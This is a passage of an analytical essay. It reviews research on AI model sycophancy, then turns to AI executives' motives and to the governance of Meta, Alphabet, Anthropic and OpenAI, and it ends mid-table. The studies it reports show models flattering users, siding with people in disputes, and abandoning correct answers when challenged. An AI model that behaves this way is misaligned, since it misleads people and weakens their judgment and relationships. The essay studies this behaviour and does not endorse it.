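Researchers also found other sources of sycophancy. Labs often use an AI model to score answers during training, and telling that model to value qualities such as supportiveness can lead it to reward agreement. In a test on one small model, emphasising rather than suppressing such qualities raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Giving models a profile of the user just before the question raised it more, by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

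The result for profiles is relevant to business incentives because users find it harder to leave an assistant that remembers their past conversations. A company might improve memory purely to keep subscribers and get a more sycophantic product as a side effect. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### How common is it, and what does it do to people?

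*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from American, Chinese and French companies. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

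The comparison with the forum makes the models look a little worse than they are, because it used only posts on which the forum had condemned the writer. Any disagreement with the forum, even a reasonable one, therefore counted as siding with the user. Still, 51% is far too high for reasonable disagreement to explain most of it.

Other estimates depend even more on how sycophancy is defined. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but that the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The second figure is a better measure of the harm.

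Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot disapproved. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic.

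In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study that included a neutral chatbot. They assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Afterwards, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but three weeks is short compared with how long people use a chatbot.

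The best evidence against serious harm is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas they would have moved further apart if the chatbot had strengthened their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

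This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions some arguments a person hasn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it reduced disagreement less, but still didn't increase it. These decisions were less personal than a quarrel with a sister, though. People probably already know most of the arguments in their own quarrels, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story, so it has less to add and more room to flatter.

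### Do people prefer to be flattered?

All four experiments that asked this involved real conversations, but they compared different things.

| Experiment | Chatbots compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 800 people, real conflicts | Sycophantic; disapproving | The sycophantic one, which they were 13% more inclined to use again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people, personal advice | Sycophantic; neutral; challenging | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
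| Naveed and Fain, 398 people, policy debates and emails | Objective; ordinary; two sycophantic ones | Any of the others over the objective one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 people, varied decisions | Ordinary; more sycophantic | The ordinary one |

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four chatbots that ran on the same OpenAI model with different instructions: one objective, one ordinary and two sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the objective chatbot was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the more sycophantic of the other two 8.7%. Yet in a separate part of the study, people found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they rated the sycophantic ones no higher than the ordinary one.

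People seem to dislike being contradicted, but they don't want endless praise either. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as they like. They sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. If they are right, competition for users will tend to keep sycophancy near its current level. A company could lose users by making its assistant much more candid or, as OpenAI found in April 2025, much more flattering.

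One exception may be personal advice, for which most people chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So developers face more pressure to make an assistant flattering if people use it mainly for companionship than if they use it for work.

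### What Meta's documents add

Social media companies have pursued engagement (how often and how long people use a product) for much longer than AI labs have. Leaks and lawsuits have made many of Meta's internal discussions public.

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and shares. According to documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021, the company's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage and proposed a fix. According to a 2020 memo, Mark Zuckerberg accepted the fix for posts about health and civic matters but did not want to extend it if that would significantly reduce measured engagement.

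School districts suing Meta have described a 2020 study called Project Mercury in court filings, which Reuters reported in November 2025. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and says the method was flawed. The plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and people who know they are taking a break may expect to feel better. The accounting charge Meta took this year to settle with the attorneys general doesn't resolve such disputes, since companies also settle claims they think they could win.

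The 2020 memo is the more useful evidence for AI because it shows executives weighing a known harm against a usage measure and partly choosing the measure. OpenAI made a similar choice when it released HH but reversed it in three days, perhaps because flattery is easy to mock in a screenshot, while a feed's preference for angry posts isn't visible in a single one.

We can't learn much about assistants from evidence about the size of social media's harms. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, often for thousands of readers, while an assistant writes for one person and can correct a false belief as easily as confirm it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that these conversations can leave people better informed.

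### Are adverts the cause?

Adverts can't have caused the GPT-4o episode directly, because ChatGPT had none at the time. OpenAI might have wanted more users so that it could sell adverts later, but more users also meant more subscribers and a stronger pitch to investors. In December 2025 Altman delayed work on adverts to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Sycophancy also isn't limited to companies that sell adverts. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested included Anthropic's Claude and models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

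Subscription companies also lose money when people leave. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question, whether to show an advert with the answer. The company should show one only if the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without adverts, which includes the chance that the user will stay and subscribe. In this model, a returning user is valuable whether the money comes from adverts or subscriptions.

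Adverts change how much a company gains from long conversations. If a short answer costs half a cent, as assumed earlier, a subscriber who asks ten more questions costs the company five cents and brings in no extra revenue. If adverts earn six cents each and appear under every sixth answer, the same ten questions bring in ten cents on average, for a gain of five. A company that relies on adverts therefore has a reason to keep people talking once its adverts are frequent enough, while one that relies on subscriptions mainly needs them to come back next month. ChatGPT's adverts were rare at first, but this incentive will grow if OpenAI shows more of them.

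Business customers probably push developers away from flattery, at least for work they can check. A programming agent that praises faulty code will annoy the programmer as soon as the code fails. The pressure is weaker for a strategy paper, where the manager who pays for the AI may also like being agreed with. None of the experiments above tested business customers, so this is an inference.

To separate these causes, a lab would do best to train copies of one model on different measures, such as immediate thumbs-ups, whether users return within a week, subscription renewals and advertising revenue. It would assign users to the copies at random, then test every copy with the same questions, including many in which the user is wrong. If the copy trained on advertising revenue were no more sycophantic than the one trained on renewals, adverts would probably not be the main problem.

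Outsiders can't run that experiment. They could compare how ChatGPT's models changed after February 2026 with how Claude, which has stayed free of adverts, changed over the same period. But the labs also changed many other things in that time, and with so few labs, a difference could easily have another cause. It would be more informative to know how much weight each lab gives to users' approval in training, and whether a fall in usage can block the release of a more candid model. Labs could publish both, and the wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal some of this information.

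## What do the executives want?

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, wrote in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 he told a court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion but that his pay had been "secondary to the mission", according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He may have wanted the money and still put the mission first. His job offered him a chance both to get rich and to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so we can't tell from his taking it which he cared about more.

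### How to judge a motive

The best evidence of what executives want is usually what they give up for it. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be mainly public-spirited or mainly after money. If 95% of public-spirited executives and 90% of the others would announce that they want to benefit the world, the announcement raises the chance that the executive is public-spirited from 50% to only 51%. But if 20% of public-spirited executives and only 2% of the others would turn down $1 billion on principle, turning it down raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

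Private records are the next best evidence because their writers weren't trying to impress the public. But lawyers choose which records a court sees, and a line about money can mislead when it is quoted out of context.

Statements to investors are less useful for judging motives. Figures for executives' pay and shareholdings are reliable because investors can sue a company that misstates them, but investors can hardly sue over whether a founder really wants to benefit humanity. Anthropic warned investors that its decisions "may conflict" with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That warning would help the company in court whether or not it ever makes such a decision. Interviews and blog posts are the weakest evidence, since exaggerating in them carries almost no risk.

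Many of the private records come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, claiming that Brockman and Sam Altman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

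The jury decided only a question about dates, so the verdict did not confirm that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", although OpenAI's lawyer claimed it did. Musk's claim that the defendants stole a charity is also unproven.

### Similar aims, different stakes

The pay figures for Pichai, Musk and the Amodeis come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The Amodeis' shareholdings come from Financial Express, and their value in the table is based on the closing price on 30 November. Altman's aim comes from a June post quoted in Mint, and the Amodeis' aim comes from the listing-day message in Hindustan Times.

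| Executive | Stated aim for AI | Pay and stake |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Salary of $1, and roughly an eighth of the company |
| Sundar Pichai (Alphabet) | AI that is helpful to everyone | $10.9 million in 2025, or $213.9 million including changes in the value of his unvested shares |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Growth in cloud computing and AI products | About $96 million in the year to June 2025, mostly in shares |
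| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | "Abundant, affordable, safe, useful" AI for everyone | Told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no OpenAI shares |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, xAI) | AI that seeks the truth, and a human settlement on Mars | Salary of $54,080, and about 5 billion SpaceX shares |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) | AI "built for the benefit of humankind" | $18.0 million and $16.4 million in 2025, and about $25 billion of shares each |

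Most of these aims are too similar to reveal much. Nadella's is the exception, since he told the court that Microsoft had never considered its partnership with OpenAI charitable, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. His statement is easier to believe than the others because it is less flattering.

### What pay can and can't show

Annual pay is a poor guide to what a founder stands to gain. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price makes Dario Amodei about $237 million richer on paper, which is 13 times his total pay for 2025. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have almost equal stakes, so Amodei gained little extra by being chief executive, although his share still made him extremely rich.

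Another billion dollars can't do much for someone who already has $25 billion. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the company's last private valuation, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the 30 November share price, the pledged shares were worth about $142 billion. If Dario Amodei honoured the pledge, he would still keep about $5 billion.

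A completed gift would be better evidence than a pledge. Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money that donors have irrevocably set aside for charity. If he donated them all, he has already given away about 2% of his holding. But even generous founders can want more money, for example to fund plans for curing diseases.

Pay can still affect timing. An executive who cares only slightly about another $100 million might launch a product in November instead of February to collect it. Anthropic's executives received share awards in 2026 that depended partly on the company completing its listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. That condition can't have mattered much to the founders. Even if all of Dario Amodei's options and restricted shares had depended on the listing, they would have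 made up only a little over 1% of his holding.

Musk's award at SpaceX is much larger and stranger. It includes one billion restricted shares, which he fully earns only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars (Fortune, 2026). The shares are split into 15 nearly equal parts, each with its own market value target (Fortune, 2026). About 300 million more shares depend on other goals, including data centres beyond Earth.

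Gerut (2026) explains in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* that the award has no deadline and that Musk can vote the shares even if he misses every target. The pay consultant Eric Hoffmann told her that Musk had a "0.00% chance" of achieving the Mars and data-centre goals. That is a bit strong for goals without a deadline, but SpaceX itself calls them "improbable".

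The award seems unlikely to change how hard Musk works. His existing shares were worth about $700 billion at the expected listing price. If SpaceX reached $7.5 trillion without issuing many more shares, they would gain about $2.3 trillion in value, while the Mars shares would add about $600 billion. The data-centre goal might encourage him to put computers in orbit, but it doesn't require a better AI model. The award's immediate benefit is votes, which suggests that Musk cared more about control than pay. He may also sincerely want to reach Mars.

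### Money or control?

The case for money as a motive is strongest for Brockman. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that he invested none of his own money in OpenAI and never made a planned $100,000 donation to the nonprofit. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that he also owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips, and that he argued for the two companies to merge.

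In 2017, Altman gave Brockman a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages his personal wealth. Musk's adviser predicted at the time that the stake would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Brockman had financial reasons to favour particular suppliers and a particular leader, though none of this proves that he chose badly for OpenAI. In his defence, he testified that he received his OpenAI stake in 2018, when nobody knew whether the company would ever make money.

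OpenAI's decision to seek profits is weaker evidence of greed than it looks, because even Musk thought the lab needed much more money than donors had given it. He wrote in 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to the Associated Press's *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. Discussion of a for-profit company began after OpenAI's system beat professional players at the video game Dota 2 in 2017. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that the lab had realised it needed "a big computer" to make progress.

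A desire for control explains some choices better than a desire for money. Altman testified that Musk at one point asked for 90% of OpenAI's shares and always insisted on a controlling stake, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). When his co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said control might pass to his children. Altman is not a neutral witness, but Sutskever also testified that Musk had pushed for control.

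Musk left OpenAI in 2018 without shares. An investor who mainly wanted money might have accepted a minority stake, but Musk may just have thought OpenAI would fail. He had written that it wasn't a "serious counterweight" to Google's DeepMind laboratory (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He told the jury that he had given OpenAI "essentially free funding" (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). At SpaceX, he secured about 85% of the votes after complaining that he had too little say at his car company, Tesla, according to Semafor.

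Altman told the court that he helped found OpenAI partly because no single person should control AGI. But in 2017 his colleagues Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him, "We don’t understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman was also thinking about running for governor of California at the time. The email is some of the best evidence in the case because two people who knew him well wrote it in private, years before the dispute reached a court.

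Former directors later complained about Altman's honesty and what Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him in 2023, called his "resistance of board oversight" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Mira Murati's testimony that, when she was chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Murati now runs a rival lab, but she risked prosecution if she lied under oath. Altman maintains that he is honest.

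If Murati is right, Altman was willing to avoid a check on his own decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his argument against Musk. That still doesn't show he wanted control for its own sake, since he may have avoided the review only to release the model quickly. Money is a weaker explanation for his behaviour if he still owns no OpenAI shares, though he has hundreds of millions of dollars in Helion, a fusion company that has been looking to work with OpenAI.

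### Google as the company to beat

Altman, Musk and Nadella all worried about Google. Altman thought Google was so far ahead that he almost didn't start OpenAI. At a 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI's founding, Musk asked the other guests whether Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, was evil.

Microsoft had a similar fear. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned Nadella in a 2019 email that Microsoft was years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and a US antitrust case against Google later made it public. Many people at Microsoft doubted OpenAI's claims at the time, so the investment was a gamble. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by 2023, and its stake is now worth an estimated $135 billion, according to NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit*.

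By the morning after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. It was prepared to take over those employees' OpenAI shares, which one co-founder estimated would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI. Nadella was apparently willing to spend that much to avoid losing them, and he testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from creating a competing company.

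After ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders worried about falling behind. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had largely retired, returned to work on its Gemini models. In a February 2025 memo to staff, he recommended a 60-hour week and wrote that the final race to AGI was under way. He can't have needed the money, because his shares were already worth more than $100 billion.

Zuckerberg likewise prepared to commit $100 billion or more before he had seen the models it would pay for, and has argued that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than wasting the money. This supports his claim to want superintelligence, but Meta has kept Muse Spark private, unlike its Llama models, and that undercuts his promise to share superintelligence.

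Fear of being overtaken probably explains more of what these executives do than any other motive. They express it in private messages as well as speeches, and it accounts for spending they can't yet justify with revenue. But it explains why they hurry better than what they want. Google had search revenue to protect, Musk thought Google might misuse AGI, and Brin may have wanted to finish work he had started as a young man.

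### Science, public benefit and the more careful lab

Scientific ambition is most convincing in people who chose the field before it paid well. Dario Amodei told Big Technology that he ignored the dot-com boom as a teenager because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth" (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). He went on to work in biology after his father died of a disease that later became curable. Hassabis studied neuroscience before founding DeepMind in 2010. Google has since given away DeepMind's predicted structures of about 200 million proteins, which are useful to researchers and cost its business little.

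Executives have also made some financial sacrifices that suggest they hope to benefit everyone. Musk gave his $38 million to a nonprofit that could never pay him a return. OpenAI's founders let that nonprofit keep about a quarter of the company, roughly seven times Brockman's stake. However, they restructured OpenAI under pressure from regulators and critics, so the size of the nonprofit's stake doesn't reflect only their generosity.

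Anthropic's founders also believe that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI soon anyway, it is better for a lab that takes the dangers seriously to be among the leaders, where it can influence other companies and governments. This argument depends on the lab actually being more careful than its rivals and not making them hurry much more. It also justifies what an ambitious scientist would want to do anyway. Some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to control AI and shut out the competition.

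OpenAI's founders also believed in 2015 that they would be more careful than Google, and Musk later gave similar reasons for starting xAI, but they can't all have been right about being the most careful.

Amodei has also argued that safety is good for business because companies want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, his motives are harder to judge, since a lab that cared only about profit would make many of the same choices. Decisions where safety costs money are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a model for more than a month to protect it from theft, and lost its Pentagon contract over limits on military use. Both suggest that Amodei's stated aims are sincere. The costs were small for a company of Anthropic's size, although it couldn't have known in advance how severely the government would respond.

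On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI is safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. thezvi concludes from the more guarded prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the industry's progress on its own, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The statements don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic could delay an unsafe model without agreeing to slow down in general. But investors had just received the prospectus, with its weaker commitment, and they would lose money from a long delay.

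### Employees can leave

Executives also have to keep their researchers, who can leave for a rival. Altman testified that Musk had damaged morale at OpenAI by asking for a ranked list of researchers and their accomplishments so that he could "take a chainsaw" to the staff. The seven founders of Anthropic all left OpenAI, so an executive who loses the trust of senior researchers may have to compete with them.

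Unvested shares make leaving expensive. If a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the share price rises fivefold in the first two, the unvested half is worth $10 million. The researcher would lose it by leaving, so a rival would have to offer about that much to match it.

This is why Microsoft's plan in November 2023 was so powerful. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft was ready to take over their shares, so they could follow him without giving up their value. The board gave in within five days. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but money probably mattered too. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

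Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they may press executives to list the company or arrange another way to sell. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had been there at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company's valuation was then $61.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of its value at the listing. OpenAI planned a sale for its employees in June 2026, partly to relieve this pressure from staff. Such sales make it easier for Altman to postpone a listing without losing staff. They also help employees afford to resign on principle.

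A stated mission also helps a lab recruit, and the people who join for that mission may object if executives abandon it. But their shares give them a reason to keep quiet. A researcher who owns $10 million of shares would lose $200,000 on paper if reporting a safety problem delayed a model and reduced the share price by 2%, and colleagues with similar holdings would lose just as much.

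## Who decides when shareholders, executives and a stated mission conflict?

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta, so if he spent $8 billion of its money on something worthless, he would lose about $1 billion and the other shareholders would lose the rest. Economists call this the agency problem. Managers are supposed to act for a company's owners, but they have their own aims and pay only part of the cost of pursuing them.

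Shareholders usually protect themselves by electing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. They can also sell their shares, which lowers the price and may tempt someone to buy the whole company and replace its managers. Neither protection works well at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic, because founders, trustees or a charity control the board.

### Jensen's argument about spare cash

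The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that this conflict is most severe in companies with more cash than good investments. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company funds every project that should earn more than its cost of capital. (The accounting measure used earlier for Meta and Alphabet differs because it subtracts all capital expenditure, good or bad.) Shareholders want this money, but managers tend to keep it because running a bigger company brings them more power and often more pay.

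Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. High oil prices in the 1970s brought in a lot of cash, and the companies kept drilling even when new wells earned less than the cost of capital. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought the owner of a department-store chain.

He proposed debt as the remedy, because a manager can cancel a share buyback at any time but can't skip an interest payment without risking bankruptcy. Managers who have the company borrow money and hand it to shareholders therefore commit themselves to paying out future cash instead of spending it.

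Meta looks a lot like Jensen's oil companies, with a very profitable main business, a loss-making headset division and no share buybacks in 2026. Its negative free cash flow doesn't rule out the problem Jensen described, since a company that spent all its spare cash on bad projects would also report none.

But the argument applies only to bad projects, and much of Meta's spending probably doesn't go to those. Better ranking models seem to earn back their cost. The argument is stronger for Meta's general-purpose models, which bring in little revenue so far and which Zuckerberg wanted before he had seen them work. They could still become very profitable, in which case the shareholders who sold in July will have been wrong to sell.

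Meta keeps and spends the money it borrows, so its debt doesn't restrain executives' spending in the way Jensen wanted. Interest payments restrain it later, but only slightly. At an assumed rate of 5%, Meta's $83.66 billion of long-term debt costs about $4.2 billion a year, or roughly 3% of the cash its operations bring in. Meta could borrow much more before its lenders had any real influence over its decisions.

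Oracle, by contrast, spends far more than its operations bring in, so it has to keep persuading lenders to lend it more. They could stop its expansion by refusing. But they would ask whether Oracle can repay them, which isn't quite the same as whether the data centres are a good use of shareholders' money.

### Who has the votes at Meta and Alphabet?

Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, according to a market report on Webull. He owns about 13% of the shares, but his carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. For every 100 shares, he therefore has about 130 of the 217 votes.

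If Meta issued more ordinary shares to pay for data centres, Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes would fall. It would have to issue about 43 new shares for every 100 existing ones before he lost his majority. Meta can issue as many of the non-voting Class C shares it announced in October as it likes without reducing that percentage. It proposed a similar class in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could give away shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

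Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no vote. In 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held about 52% of the votes with about 6% of the shares. Neither has a majority alone, but they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they agreed. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg can't be removed as chief executive without his own consent. Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, so their outside shareholders could in principle replace the board.

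Founders argue that extra votes protect them from short-term pressure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. This is a reasonable argument for research that takes ten years to pay off, but the extra votes equally protect founders from pressure to correct a mistake that takes as long to become obvious.

### Proposals that can't pass

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2025 Meta and Alphabet both faced proposals about AI, including the data they use to train models. Such proposals usually ask for a report. Most are only advisory even if they pass, and at these two companies they can't pass without the founders' support.

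The published totals understate outside shareholders' support for proposals. Suppose a proposal at Meta gets 16% of the vote, losing by about five to one, and Zuckerberg opposes it. If everyone voted, outside shareholders cast 40% of all votes, so the 16% in favour amounts to 40% of their votes. If they cast only four-fifths of the votes they hold, about 46% of the votes they cast were in favour.

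Meta resisted activist shareholders' proposals on child safety for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same subject, according to The Straits Times. A report to shareholders might not have prevented the harm or the settlement, but the activists had identified a real financial risk and had no way to make Zuckerberg take it seriously.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

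Anthropic divided its votes in a more complicated way before it listed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
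| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |

The seven founders together own about as much of Anthropic as Zuckerberg owns of Meta. Each has an equal say in how to use the single Class F share, so any four of them control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven.

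Amazon and Google have a large economic interest in Anthropic but no say in ordinary votes. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but this only splits the same 49.9% of the vote among more people. Both companies also have contracts with Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

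### Who wins an election at Anthropic?

Anthropic has seven directors. Suppose every public shareholder wants to replace all of them because the company has delayed a profitable model.

1. The general vote fills three seats. Four founders can direct 50.1% of that vote, so they win all three, even if the other three founders side with the public.
2. The trust fills the remaining four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Public shareholders have no vote here and neither do the founders.
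3. The shareholders have therefore won nothing, and can only sell.

If the founders and the trust disagree, the trust can replace its four directors, who make up a majority of the board. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can choose directors who are willing to. On paper, then, the trustees have the most power in a dispute over who runs Anthropic.

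The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so three people can form a majority. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees after giving notice to a committee of the board. According to Anthropic, they hold no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. The founders have some informal influence because Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives the notice, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

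### Can anyone change the trust's powers?

The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on the rules that protect it. When Anthropic set it up, the trust could elect one of five directors, and later two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Critics soon noticed that shareholders could apparently override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported that the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware, did set a voting threshold for changing the trust, but described this as only slightly reassuring.

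Under Delaware's ordinary rules, the board has to propose any change to a company's charter, and shareholders then have to approve it. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders have most of the shareholder votes. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would reduce its powers, which would give the trust a second chance to refuse. Amazon and Google could likewise vote on a change that harmed their own class. This route therefore requires the trust's consent to weaken it and the founders' consent to give it new powers.

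A charter can also include a procedure for overruling a particular class of shareholders. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would explain why employees have votes on limited matters. If this reading is correct, the trustees can resist outside investors but not the founders and employees acting together. The trustees' power would matter most if the founders wanted to do something that many employees opposed.

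The balance will change once most of the founders have left. The Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. An investor seeking control would need several years to win the general seats, and the trust would still elect the majority. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current members of the board's safety committee give some support to that description. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations, but neither is known for work on the dangers of AI.

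### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's contract

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, and investors can't outvote it. The foundation's safety committee can also veto decisions that affect safety.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the foundation is independent in practice. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. The foundation might still stop a release, but most of its directors would be overruling a board they belong to.

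Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, slightly more than the foundation. Microsoft's shares gave it no power to choose the directors, and its more important rights came from its contract with OpenAI. Under the original agreements, Microsoft could use the technology OpenAI built before reaching AGI, but not AGI itself, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. The founders meant these terms to keep AGI out of a commercial investor's hands.

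Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its newest models from Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to want it never declared. There was no agreed test for AGI, so a declaration could easily have ended in court.

The October 2025 terms changed this in several ways:

| Question | Original terms | Terms announced in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
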